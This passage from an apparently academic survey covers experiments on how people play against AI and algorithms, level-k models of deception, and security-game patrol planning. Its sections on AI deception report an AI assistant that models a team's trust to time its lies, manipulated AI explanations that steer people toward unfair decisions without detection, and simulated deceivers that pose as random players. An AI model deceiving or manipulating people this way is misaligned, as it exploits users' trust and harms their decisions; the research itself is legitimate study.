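A single conversation before the first round produced nearly all of the gain. Without it, GPT-5.2 opened almost every match by cooperating, while people did so only 50 to 65 per cent of the time. When cooperation broke down in these matches, the person had defected first 99.6 per cent of the time.

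Unlike the second players in the Trust game, these people mostly lost by defecting. GPT-5.2 generally cooperated at first and then copied the person's previous move. A match lasts five rounds on average, so someone who always defects against such a partner can expect 105 points (37 + 4 × 17), compared with 150 for someone who always cooperates. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40 per cent of the people who could not talk to GPT-5.2 were trying to defect throughout.

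When they talked before every round, people cooperated 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. This difference is borderline significant and shrinks to 3 points in the last three matches. It is also poor evidence about the effect of the label, because GPT-5.2 was a more reliable partner than a student and wrote much longer messages about strategy. Both groups that talked to GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster, and the other two were in Birmingham. A difference between the two student populations could easily produce a gap of 8 points, though probably not the 35-point gain from conversation. Since no pairs of people played without talking, the experiment can't show whether conversation helps more with a machine than with a person.

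### More selfish, more rational or unchanged

March concludes that people generally become more selfish and more rational when they play against computers. The evidence for selfishness comes mainly from public goods games, in which each player can keep her money or contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. People contribute about half as much when the other players are computers. The remaining contributions probably reflect confusion about the game, since no other person benefits from them.

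People tend to act more rationally when they don't have to worry about other people's mistakes. In one experimental asset market, one person traded with programs that she knew would follow the equilibrium strategy. Prices strayed half as far from the asset's true value as they did when all the traders were human. Bidders were also less prone to overpay against computers in auctions for an object that was worth the same to everyone, but whose exact value was unknown.

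In other auctions, where each bidder knows what the object is worth to her, people deviated about as far from the equilibrium against computers as against people, so their mistakes seem to have little to do with what they expect from others. Players in the Colonel Blotto tournament also barely changed how they played against language models.

Computers can also make people more cooperative. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that March describes, people cooperated more when there was a 50 per cent chance that their partner was a program playing tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. These players had good reason to expect that cooperating would increase their own payoffs.

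Most of these experiments were not designed to isolate the effect of the label. In about half of them, the computers followed an equilibrium strategy, which the experimenters usually explained to the players, so the opponent's identity, its behaviour and the player's information about it all changed together. March points out that players may take the explanation as advice on how to play. In one of the early public goods experiments, the researchers announced what the computers would contribute before people chose, which turned a simultaneous game into one where the person moved second.

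### Expecting algorithms in a market

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing only what people expect. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, did this with a kind of experimental market that often produces bubbles, in which the price rises well above what the asset will pay out and then crashes. In two versions of the experiment, all the traders were human, but only those in one version knew this. Those in the other thought that algorithms might be trading too, and their markets had clearly smaller bubbles.

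The traders did not know exactly how the algorithms would trade, so they must have relied on their own assumptions. One possible reason for the smaller bubbles is that buying an overpriced asset makes sense only if someone else will pay more for it later, and traders may have doubted that an algorithm would.

This effect may not be general. *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experimental results on algorithmic trading as mixed. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) found that telling people robots might be present had no effect on how accurate prices were. Normann and Sternberg (2021) studied collusion between firms in laboratory markets, some of which included an algorithm. Collusion did not differ significantly between people who were certain that an algorithm was present and people who were not, even though participants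 seemed to regard algorithms as more disruptive than people.

### Separating the label from the play

Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, compared how people learn when playing against human and machine opponents. Reward-based learners repeat whatever has been rewarded, while belief-based learners predict the opponent's next move and respond to it. The most sophisticated belief-based learners also consider how their own past moves will influence the opponent. The game favours one of its two players. Her largest possible payoff comes from the action she should choose two-thirds of the time in equilibrium, while the other player's comes from an action he should choose only a third of the time. To play well, he has to resist the temptation to choose it more often.

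Sixty-four students played this game against each other, and another 76 played against algorithms, knowing that their opponent was a program that adapted to them. Among the more sophisticated half of the students in the favoured role, those who played against algorithms learned in a more sophisticated way than those who played against people. Griessinger and colleagues found no such difference in the other role, and no significant difference in the points students won against algorithms and against people in either role.

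Even this limited result may have causes other than the label. The students who played each other were in Lyon, while those who played the algorithms were in Trento. The algorithms' settings matched the average student's, but each algorithm learned in a single way, whereas the students varied in how they learned. The students facing an algorithm were also told that it adapted, which may have prompted them to think about their influence on it.

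The Trento experiment gives better evidence about the effect of how an algorithm plays than about the effect of telling people they face one. Each student played against two algorithms that were described in the same way, one of which took account of its own influence on the student. Students in the favoured role won fewer points against that algorithm, while students in the other role did about equally well against both.

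In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) more cleanly separated the effect of what people were told about their opponent from the effect of how the opponent played. They had 1,847 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against another person, an algorithm that copied how people had played, or an algorithm trained to maximise its own earnings. Everyone knew which kind of opponent they had. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a match, excluding their first three matches.

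| Chance of another round | Against a person | Against the copying algorithm | Against the profit-maximising algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 55% | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 85% | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The copying algorithm played like a person, so the drop of 11 to 23 points between the first two columns is mostly an effect of the label. Part of the drop may come from people correctly assuming that nobody would receive the algorithm's earnings. In the third column, both the description of the opponent and the way it played were different. When the chance of another round was 40 or 55 per cent, the profit-maximising algorithm never opened by cooperating, and people learned to defect too. At 85 per cent it always opened by cooperating, yet people still cooperated with it less than with one another.

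Telling people that their opponent is a program can also make them more cooperative, as it did in the longer games of Wang, Zhou and colleagues' extortion experiment. Karpus and colleagues cite the opposite result from other repeated games, where algorithms could get people to cooperate only while the people believed they were playing a person.

These shifts in play are a problem for a machine trained on how people treat each other. The profit-maximising algorithm had trained against the copying algorithm, whose data came from people who knew they were playing people. With an 85 per cent chance of another round, the profit-maximiser averaged 56 points a round against human opponents, who averaged 87. The copying algorithm averaged 63. The profit-maximiser's strategy probably relied on more cooperation than people were willing to give a machine.

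## How does a deeper reasoner deceive a shallower one?

A player who can work out how someone will interpret a message can choose the message to mislead them. But game theory seems to rule this out between enemies. Suppose an attacker can announce where she will strike, and the defender loses whatever she gains. The announcement does not bind her or directly affect either side's payoff. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk. If the defender could learn anything useful from it, he would act on it and gain, so she would lose. She would do better to make it uninformative. In equilibrium, the announcement carries no information and the defender ignores it.

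Real enemies sometimes act on each other's signals. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, uses the Allied invasion of France in 1944 as an example, while admitting that the history was much more complex. The Allies could land at Calais or in Normandy. Calais was the better target if nobody defended it, and the Germans knew this. The Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais. The Germans put too much of their defence at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

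It is not clear why the Germans took any notice of a signal that an enemy could so easily fake. It is also unclear why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't threaten Normandy and take Calais, the bigger prize.

A true message can also deceive. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a bluff, chooses that road and walks into the ambush.

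### Lying to people who follow rules

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains such cases by assuming that some players follow level-k rules. He assumes that people first take a message literally, even from an enemy, and only then think about motives. A level-0 sender therefore tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it, while players at higher levels choose best responses to lower-level players. Crawford does not use the usual level-0 assumption, random choice, because equilibrium already predicts random announcements.

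| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the truth | Believes the message |
| 1 | Lies | Believes the message |
| 2 | Lies | Inverts the message |
| 3 | Tells the truth, expecting disbelief | Inverts the message |

Crawford puts Cao Cao at level 2 and Kongming at level 3.

The model also includes sophisticated players, who know how common each rule is and choose the best response to the whole mixture, including one another. Suppose an undefended landing is worth 5 to the Allies at Calais and 4 in Normandy, and a defended landing is worth nothing. Half of the possible German commanders believe messages, a quarter invert them and a quarter are sophisticated.

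An invader who follows a rule of level 1 or higher is certain that his trick will work. He announces Normandy if he expects to be believed and Calais if he doesn't, and lands at Calais either way. When enough of the invaders who send each message follow such rules, a sophisticated German defends Calais whatever the message. A sophisticated Allied commander then has four options.

| Announce | Land | Germans who defend the wrong place | Average gain |
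|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 3/4 × 4 = 3 |
| Normandy | Calais | Believers | 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 1/2 × 4 = 2 |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters | 1/4 × 5 = 1.25 |

The Allies' best option is what they actually did, which was to fake an army threatening Calais and land at Normandy. Its payoff is 3, compared with about 2.2 in the equilibrium without messages. This explains both puzzles. The fake army fools believers because they follow a rule, and the Allies settle for Normandy because the more careful Germans are guarding Calais. Those Germans also lose, but they would have defended Calais even without the message, so it did not fool them.

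Crawford finds that, for plausible numbers, whenever sophisticated players are scarce, the sophisticated sender picks the message that misleads the most common kind of rule-follower, then takes the smaller prize. If sophisticated players are common in both roles, messages make no difference to the outcome. So deceiving an enemy in this model requires enough shallow reasoners in the population. The deceiver also has to know which rule most of them follow, because the fake army would have misled few Germans if most had taken messages to mean the opposite.

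### How much do people reveal?

An adviser's interests usually overlap with those of the person taking the advice. A stock analyst may want clients to make money but also want them to buy stocks. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that the more these interests differ, the less information the adviser can convey in equilibrium.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested this in the laboratory. The sender sees a number s, which is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action a from 1 to 9. The receiver earns 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points, so she wants a to equal s. The sender earns 110 − 10|s + d − a|^1.4, so he wants a to equal s + d.

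| Gap in interests (d) | What the sender reveals in the most informative equilibrium | Predicted correlation between number and action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | Whether it is 1 or 3, or higher | 0.87 |
| 2 | Whether or not it is 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 |

Senders revealed less as the gap widened, but they still revealed more than these equilibria allow, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. With a gap of 4, a message of 5 should carry no information about the true number, but when senders sent it, the number was 1 in 44 per cent of cases and 5 in 29 per cent. Levels of reasoning account for both peaks. An honest sender says 5 when the number is 5, and a level-1 sender expects to be believed, so he names the action he wants, which is 5 when the number is 1.

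Cai and Wang could assign about 75 per cent of their subjects to a type, and found no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds. Yet both senders and receivers earned about as much on average as they would have in equilibrium. Partners changed at random, so a sender's exaggeration fooled some receivers while others discounted it too heavily. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, used a similar game with numbers from 1 to 5, in which the sender wanted an action 0, 1 or 2 above the true number. In their level-k model, each level of sender exaggerates by one more gap, and each level of receiver takes one more gap off. (A level-1 receiver here responds to a level-1 sender, so the numbering differs slightly from the one for Calais and Normandy.) If the gap is b, and we ignore the ends of the scale, a level-j sender and a level-k receiver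 end up with the action

a = s + (j − k)b.

The receiver gets what she wants when both reason at the same level, and the sender gets what he wants when he is exactly one level higher. Suppose the number is 2 and the gap is 1, so the sender wants the receiver to choose 3. A level-2 sender says 4, and a level-1 receiver subtracts 1 and chooses 3. A level-3 sender would say 5, and the same receiver would choose 4, which is higher than he wants.

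When senders and receivers had identical interests, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When their interests differed by 1 or 2, senders exaggerated but still revealed more than equilibrium predicts, and receivers chose higher actions than the senders' honesty justified. Their choices were close to those expected of level-1, level-2 and level-3 reasoners. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants. A dislike of lying could also explain why some senders are honest, but not why the lies tend to match what a reasoner at a particular level would say.

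Wang and colleagues also recorded where senders looked on the screen, and the senders' eye movements fitted level-k reasoning. Using these records and the messages, the researchers could predict the true number about twice as often as equilibrium implies. Receivers with the same predictions could have earned 16 to 21 per cent more. A good model of the other player can therefore help the target of a lie as well as the liar.

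### Passing for a random player

Over repeated encounters, a deceiver can create a false impression and then exploit it. In a 1985 model by Sobel, an enemy whom the receiver may take for a friend tells the truth until it can gain enough by lying, and then lies. Alon and colleagues simulated a deceiver that does something similar with offers of money.

Their main game is an ultimatum game played for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of 1 unit of money, in steps of a tenth, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver is a level-1 player that considers three kinds of sender, none of which reasons about the receiver. One makes offers at random. The other two haggle, starting near zero and raising the offer after each rejection, but one insists on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5.

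The receiver should reject low offers from a haggler, because this brings higher ones, but should accept any offer from a random sender, because rejecting it has no effect on the next one. A level-2 sender can simulate this reasoning, and it does best by passing for a random sender. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a haggler would almost never make, so the receiver becomes confident that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

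The receiver updates its beliefs correctly at every step. Suppose that it starts with equal odds on the three types, that the first offer is 0.5, and that a haggler would open with 0.5 only once in 1,000 games. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11, so the probability that this sender is random becomes

(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 98 per cent.

The low offers that follow do not correct this. A random sender is as likely to offer 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 as 0.5, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6, since each sequence has probability (1/11)⁴. The drop doesn't look like haggling either, because a haggler repeats an offer once the receiver has accepted it. The sender's real type is not among the three that the receiver is comparing.

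Alon and colleagues report that the deceiver kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected it to, depending on the minimum it insisted on. These figures measure how wrong the receiver's expectations were, not how much more the deceiver earned than an honest sender would have.

In a second game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and only the first player knows which of two payoff tables applies. A non-reasoning first player picks the row that is better on average, which reveals the table and lets the second player choose a column where it loses nothing. A deeper first player opens with the row that suits the other table, so the second player infers the wrong table and chooses a column where it loses 4 points a round. But a second player who reasons one level deeper than the bluffer recognises the bluff and wins 2 points a round. The bluffer cannot represent such an opponent,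 so it attributes the surprising choices to noise. Any player in this hierarchy can therefore deceive or be deceived, depending on the opponent.

The most important assumption in these simulations is that the victim cannot conceive of being deceived, which is not true of people. Someone who receives one good offer and then a string of poor ones may well become suspicious and reject the offers out of annoyance, just as many students refused to cooperate with extortionate programs even though this lowered their own payoffs. The 40 to 70 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what an AI system could take from a person in this game.

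### Advice that misleads people

Experiments with people have used a simpler deceiver, which predicts how people respond to advice and doesn't need nested beliefs. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 75 students in 25 teams of three answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. Team members saw the assistant's answer during a discussion, then divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so members had a reason to work out whom to trust.

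For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. For the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score, and nobody had told the students it would. A wrong answer could lower the score immediately but would also reduce the team's trust in the assistant, so the assistant used a model of that trust to decide when to lie. When it lied, it backed the answer of the team's most accurate member so far, if that person was wrong in that round.

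Musaffar and colleagues tried two models of trust. One was a formula from earlier research, based on counts of the assistant's right and wrong answers. The other was a neural network trained on how teams had assigned their points. Scores fell in both groups, but only the 13 teams facing the neural network did significantly worse than in their own first ten rounds. They also did significantly worse than the 12 teams facing the formula. This suggests that an assistant with a more accurate model of people can lie more effectively, although the two assistants also planned their lies differently. It is harder to say how much the timing of the lies contributed to the drop in scores, because no team played the last 15 rounds with an honest assistant or with one that lied at random.

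Student teams facing the neural network gave its answers fewer and fewer points as the game went on, but according to Musaffar and colleagues, this distrust came only after significant harm. The experiment measured how much influence people gave the assistant, not whether they thought it was lying, so there is no detection rate. The students learned the correct answer after every round. With advice on medical or legal questions, feedback may come much later or never, so distrust could take longer to develop.

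An AI system can also influence people without changing its advice. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) altered only the explanations for an AI's recommendations, which showed how much each feature of a case had counted towards the recommendation. They first trained neural networks on the decisions of 272 people in four tasks: judging whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased and whether a comment was toxic. The networks predicted people's decisions with 65 to 79 per cent accuracy. Li and Yin then searched for explanations that would push people towards decisions the researchers had chosen while still supporting the AI's recommendation.

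One version altered the explanations to make people treat two groups unequally, for example by judging men to be high earners and women to be low earners. The study compared 310 people who saw these explanations with 603 who saw explanations from two standard methods. The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair on at least one of two measures in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, judging toxic comments, the effect was only marginally significant.

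People rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong, but the evidence is indirect. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so they couldn't compare the two, and a usefulness rating doesn't measure whether someone suspects tampering. People warned about tampering might have noticed it more often.

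Li and Yin used the same method to help people follow the AI when it was probably right and overrule it when it was probably wrong. This made decisions significantly more accurate in every task except judging toxic comments, where people using the standard explanations were already right more than 80 per cent of the time.

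## How are patrols planned against attackers who reason imperfectly?

A model of how people choose can also help protect an airport or a wildlife park. Guards can't be everywhere at once, and if they follow a fixed timetable, an attacker who watches for long enough will learn where the gaps are. In a security game, the defender therefore commits to random patrols that guard each target with a set probability. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day, and chooses one target. This makes the defender a Stackelberg leader, who can benefit from committing to probabilities.

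Suppose the defender guards target i with probability xᵢ. An attacker gains Rᵢ if he finds it unguarded and gets Pᵢ, usually a penalty, if he is caught. On average, attacking it is worth

Uᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ + xᵢPᵢ.

A perfect attacker picks the target with the highest value. This takes only one step of reasoning, because he already knows the defender's plan, so shallow reasoning is not the main problem for human attackers. They do choose noisily, however. Under quantal response, an attacker chooses target i with probability

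qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / (e^(λU₁) + … + e^(λUₙ)),

where n is the number of targets and λ is his precision. With a precision of 0 he chooses at random, and as it rises he comes closer to a best response. This is often called a logit attacker.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard has to protect two targets, worth 3 and 1 to the attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The best plan against an attacker who reasons perfectly is to guard the first target 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent. Attacking the first target is then worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 on average, and attacking the second is worth 1 × 0.75 = 0.75.

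Against a logit attacker with a precision of 1, the defender does better to cover the first target about 88 per cent of the time. The targets are then worth 0.36 and 0.88. A perfect attacker would always choose the second target, but the logit attacker still attacks the first 37 per cent of the time, so the defender loses 0.37 × 0.36 + 0.63 × 0.88, or about 0.69.

| Cover on the first target | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss to a logit attacker |
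|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The second plan leaves the defender 0.06 better off if the defender is right about the attacker, and 0.13 worse off if the attacker reasons perfectly. It is worth using only if the chance that the attacker reasons perfectly is below about a third.

The first plan loses 0.75 to any attacker because it is also the defender's minimax strategy. This is a special feature of games in which one side loses exactly what the other gains. In other games, the attacker may not most want the targets that matter most to the defender, so a plan for a perfect attacker can leave an important target almost unguarded on the assumption that he will prefer another one.

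### From the airport to the laboratory

The first working systems were designed for attackers who always choose their best response. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that has randomised road checkpoints and dog patrols at the airport since August 2007. ARMOR uses an algorithm called DOBSS to find the best plan against such attackers, and the police can override its schedule.

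An attacker might also strike without watching the patrols first. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, in a class of games that includes ARMOR's, the best strategy for the defender to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides choose at once. The defender can therefore use the same plan without knowing whether the attacker has watched the patrols. The proof assumes that the attacker is perfectly rational.

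Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether this assumption makes patrols much less effective, so researchers tested it in games where people play the attacker. The usual game has three guards and eight doors, modelled on the airport's eight terminals. Players see what they could win or lose at each door, and usually how likely it is to be guarded.

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010), 218 people played 2,960 games against DOBSS plans, plans from a new algorithm called COBRA, and some simpler plans. COBRA allows for two human weaknesses. An attacker may settle for any target worth nearly as much as the best one (within 2.5 points in these tests), so COBRA guards against whichever of these would hurt the defender most. An attacker who has seen little of the patrols may also assume that every door is equally likely to be guarded, so COBRA uses beliefs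 partway between that assumption and the truth.

In one set of payoffs, when players saw the exact probabilities, the defender averaged −0.33 points with a version of COBRA and −2.19 with DOBSS. Pita and colleagues had expected this version to do badly because it assumed that players would partly ignore the probabilities. In another set of payoffs, DOBSS did significantly better than every other plan when players saw the probabilities. The researchers found settings with which COBRA did better there too, but only after seeing these results.

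### Why the perfect-attacker plan fails against people

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested BRQR, which uses the quantal response formula to plan against a noisy attacker. They estimated the attacker's precision from earlier players' choices, as 0.76 for one group and 0.55 for another. At least 80 people recruited online then played against each plan. BRQR did significantly better than DOBSS in six of seven sets of payoffs, and better than COBRA in five.

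The published choices for the first set of payoffs help to explain why. The table shows four of its eight targets.

| Target | Defender's loss if unguarded | Guarded under DOBSS | Attacked under DOBSS | Guarded under BRQR | Attacked under BRQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 49% | 17% | 57% | 3% |
| 4 | 1 | 36% | 1% | 21% | 30% |
| 6 | 5 | 59% | 23% | 47% | 33% |
| 8 | 5 | 7% | 36% | 18% | 6% |

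The DOBSS plan made all eight targets worth about the same to an attacker, roughly 1.65 points. It was designed for an attacker who would break the tie in the defender's favour and attack target 6, where guards would catch him 59 per cent of the time. A tiny change in the plan is often enough to make a perfect attacker do this. But more than a third of the players chose target 8, which was almost never guarded, and the defender averaged about −1.6 points. The BRQR plan put more guards on target 8 and fewer on target 4, where an attack did little damage, and the defender averaged about +0.2.

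Against a perfect attacker, the defender would have averaged about 2.7 with DOBSS and 0.7 with BRQR. BRQR, which plans for noise, therefore scores 2 points lower than DOBSS if the attacker is perfect, and 1.8 points higher if he chooses as these people did. BRQR also has the milder worst case. If everyone attacked target 8, the defender would average −2.5 with BRQR and −4.0 with DOBSS.

COBRA protects less well against unlikely choices because it sharply separates targets worth nearly as much as the best one from all the others, whereas quantal response gives every target some chance of being attacked. In another set of payoffs, players who attacked one target gained 1 point if it was unguarded and lost 10 if it was guarded. COBRA treated this target as too unattractive to need much protection, yet about 10 per cent of players chose it.

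BRQR can still underestimate how strongly people are drawn to the least guarded target. Yang and colleagues used four new sets of payoffs to test a version that gave this target more weight. In the two sets where the defender faced a large penalty for losing that target, more than 10 per cent of players attacked it under BRQR and nobody did under the new version.

### Is it safer not to model the attacker?

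A defender who doubts every model of the attacker can use her minimax strategy. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, this strategy usually had the best worst-case result, but its average result was significantly worse than BRQR's in all seven sets of payoffs.

An algorithm called MATCH is less cautious. It limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker does something other than his best response. If the attacker loses 2 points by making a mistake, the defender can lose at most 2β points, where β is a number she chooses in advance. He can therefore hurt her badly only by choosing something that is also bad for himself. MATCH does not require a prediction of which mistakes he will make, and it beat BRQR in a comparison using more than 100 sets of payoffs.

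Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded with a better model of people, SUQR. It keeps the quantal response formula but replaces a target's average value with a weighted sum of what a player sees on the screen:

−9.85 × probability of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty.

Here the penalty is a negative number. Raising a target's cover by ten percentage points cuts the odds that it, rather than another given target, is attacked by about 63 per cent, while an extra point of reward raises them by about 45 per cent. The reward counts for just as much when the target is almost certainly guarded, which is a strange way to evaluate a gamble. The model still describes people better than ordinary quantal response does, fitting players' choices in 51 of 100 sets of payoffs, compared with 8.

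In experiments with 547 people playing 11,102 games, plans based on SUQR did better than MATCH. In the eight-door game, they were significantly better in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and significantly worse in one. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Against these experts, the SUQR plan did better than DOBSS in all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly in 19. Its lead over MATCH was much smaller. It did significantly better in six sets and worse in three.

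The experts were somewhat more precise than the online players, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but far from perfect. Nguyen and colleagues had estimated the SUQR weights from only 33 other people playing ten games. A defender can therefore benefit from a model of one group when facing another, though probably less than from a model of the group it faces. In a larger game with 24 targets, the old weights gave eight significant wins over MATCH and three losses. Weights estimated from people playing that game gave eleven wins and one loss.

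*Beyond Best Response* (2026) applies quantal response to defensive deception, as insurance against the defender having the wrong model of the attacker. Whether planning for a noisy attacker works as insurance depends on the game. It narrowed the range of results the defender could get in Yang and colleagues' first set of payoffs, but widened it in a game with one guard and two targets, because the plan for a perfect attacker was already completely safe there.

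### Poachers who come back

Poachers attack repeatedly, so rangers can learn from earlier attacks, whereas airport attackers may strike only once. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had people play poachers in a park of 25 cells with nine rangers. Each group played five rounds over a few weeks, with about 38 people finishing all five. The defender used the minimax strategy in the first round, then used one of several models to update the plan after each round.

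Most of the models did badly at first. With one layout of animals, the defender averaged −5.26 in the second round using a version of SUQR, compared with −0.18 if she kept to the minimax strategy. Kar and colleagues blamed the narrow range of guard probabilities the players had seen, not a lack of data. The defender could learn little from the players' choices about how they would respond to other probabilities. The game with one guard and two targets illustrates the problem. When the guard covers the first target 75 per cent of the time, both targets are equally attractive, so logit attackers of every precision divide their attacks evenly. The defender therefore cannot learn how precise they are, however long she watches.

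The original SUQR formula failed in a different way, because when fitted to the first round it implied that poachers were attracted to guards. Kar and colleagues prove that the best plan against such poachers has no randomness, so some cells would never be guarded. They fixed the formula by allowing for people's distorted sense of probability. The players seemed to treat low and medium chances of meeting a ranger as lower than they were, and high chances as higher.

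Their own model, SHARP, also assumes that poachers learn from experience. On average, 75 per cent of the players who had succeeded in one round attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52 per cent of those who had failed. SHARP scores each kind of cell by

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures),

averages this over the rounds so far, and raises or lowers the cell's predicted appeal to match. If players have not yet seen a particular kind of cell, it uses the scores of the five most similar ones. It gives these scores only a quarter of their full weight after the first round, and full weight after the fourth.

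SHARP did significantly better than the other models throughout. But in the second round with the layout above, it averaged −0.10, barely better than the minimax strategy's −0.18, so at that stage it mainly avoided a very bad result. The comparison did not include a plan for an attacker who reasons perfectly.

The worst performer was a version of the model that researchers had originally used in PAWS, a system for planning real anti-poaching patrols. Later work on PAWS moved away from quantal response models. In 2017, Kar, Ford and colleagues reported that INTERCEPT, a system based on decision trees, predicted poaching in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park better than such models did. In a one-month field test there, it led rangers to a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares. In 2020, Xu and colleagues reported that the predictions of a newer version of PAWS also performed well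 in larger field tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia.

These tests are good evidence that a model can predict where poachers will be active. Finding more snares is weaker evidence that the patrols save animals, because poachers may set their snares elsewhere once they notice the rangers' new routes.

### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

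If a defender learns from attacks, an attacker can choose his attacks to mislead her. Suppose a perfect attacker faces one guard and two targets, and imitates a logit attacker so that the defender keeps covering the first target 88 per cent of the time. He gains 0.69 a round while pretending, instead of the 0.75 he could get if she knew he reasoned perfectly, and 0.88 when he stops. One round of exploiting her therefore makes up for about two rounds of pretence. She may eventually notice that he no longer attacks the first target, but by then he may have gained more than he lost by pretending.

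Gan and colleagues objected in 2019 that when a defender tries to learn an attacker's payoffs from his choices, he can mislead her by responding as if he had different payoffs. They found that his best deception normally leads her to adopt her minimax strategy, which she could have worked out without learning anything about him.

One proposal is for the defender to commit to a policy that states in advance which patrol plan she will use for each type of attacker she might identify. She can then choose the plans so that an attacker gains less by pretending to be another type. In simulations, this did significantly better than ignoring possible deception. MATCH is a simpler defence because it doesn't require learning how the attacker makes mistakes, but it still relies on knowing his payoffs, which he may also be able to fake.

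Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, found the same weakness outside security games. They studied people who let learning programs play for them and can give their own program false information. Suppose two firms in a Cournot market each have a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If both tell their programs the truth, each earns 1/36. If one firm tells its program that its cost is 3/8, the program produces more, the rival's program learns to produce less, and the first firm earns 1/32, the same as it would as a Stackelberg leader. If both firms lie as much as is worthwhile, they produce too much and each earns only 1/50.

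### People as defenders

People can also defend against a program. In *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017), 927 people each played 100 rounds against a simulated hacker. In each round, the defender chose whether to monitor a network, and the hacker chose whether to attack it. A defender who monitored lost 2 points if there was no attack and gained 3 on average if there was one. A defender who didn't monitor lost 10 if the hacker attacked. Everyone started with 200 points, and a defender who monitored at random two-thirds of the time would finish with about 67 on average, whatever the hacker did.

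| Simulated hacker | Best result the defender could expect | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax strategy | 67 | 67 |
| Attacks at random half the time | 250 | 156 |
| Responds to the defender's past choices | 396 | 132 |

The adaptive hacker used fictitious play, so a defender who understood it could have exploited it more than the random or minimax hacker. People captured only about a fifth of the possible gain over the guaranteed 67 points, against about half with the random hacker. For this reason, Moisan and Gonzalez recommend adaptive strategies over random ones, and they describe the minimax strategy as easy to exploit. Their own results suggest the opposite, since a defender gets the same average against the minimax hacker whatever she does, and people scored lowest against it.

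Clear information helped people against the adaptive hacker. They averaged 163 points when the screen showed a single payoff for each outcome, but only 107 when they didn't know how likely monitoring was to stop an attack. Clear information made no significant difference against the other two hackers. Moisan and Gonzalez suggest giving human defenders software that estimates the average payoff of each outcome, so they can concentrate on what the attacker is doing.

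## Do a few sophisticated players correct or amplify the mistakes of the rest?

Many people in a market can make the same mistake at once, and other players may foresee it. Sometimes those players earn more by going along with the mistake than by betting against it and correcting the market.

Whether sophisticated players gain more by amplifying the mistakes of the rest or by correcting them depends on whether the players' choices are strategic complements, like the prices rival firms set, or strategic substitutes, like the quantities they produce. Investors' bids for a share are complements, because an investor who expects others to pay more next month will pay more today. Farmers' decisions about how many pigs to raise are substitutes, because a farmer who expects others to raise a lot of pigs expects a low price for pork and raises fewer.

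### How much of the mistake remains

Suppose each player chooses a number, and each player's best response is c + bA, where A is the average choice and b is between −1 and 1. Choices are complements if b is positive and substitutes if it is negative. In equilibrium, everyone chooses A* = c/(1 − b).

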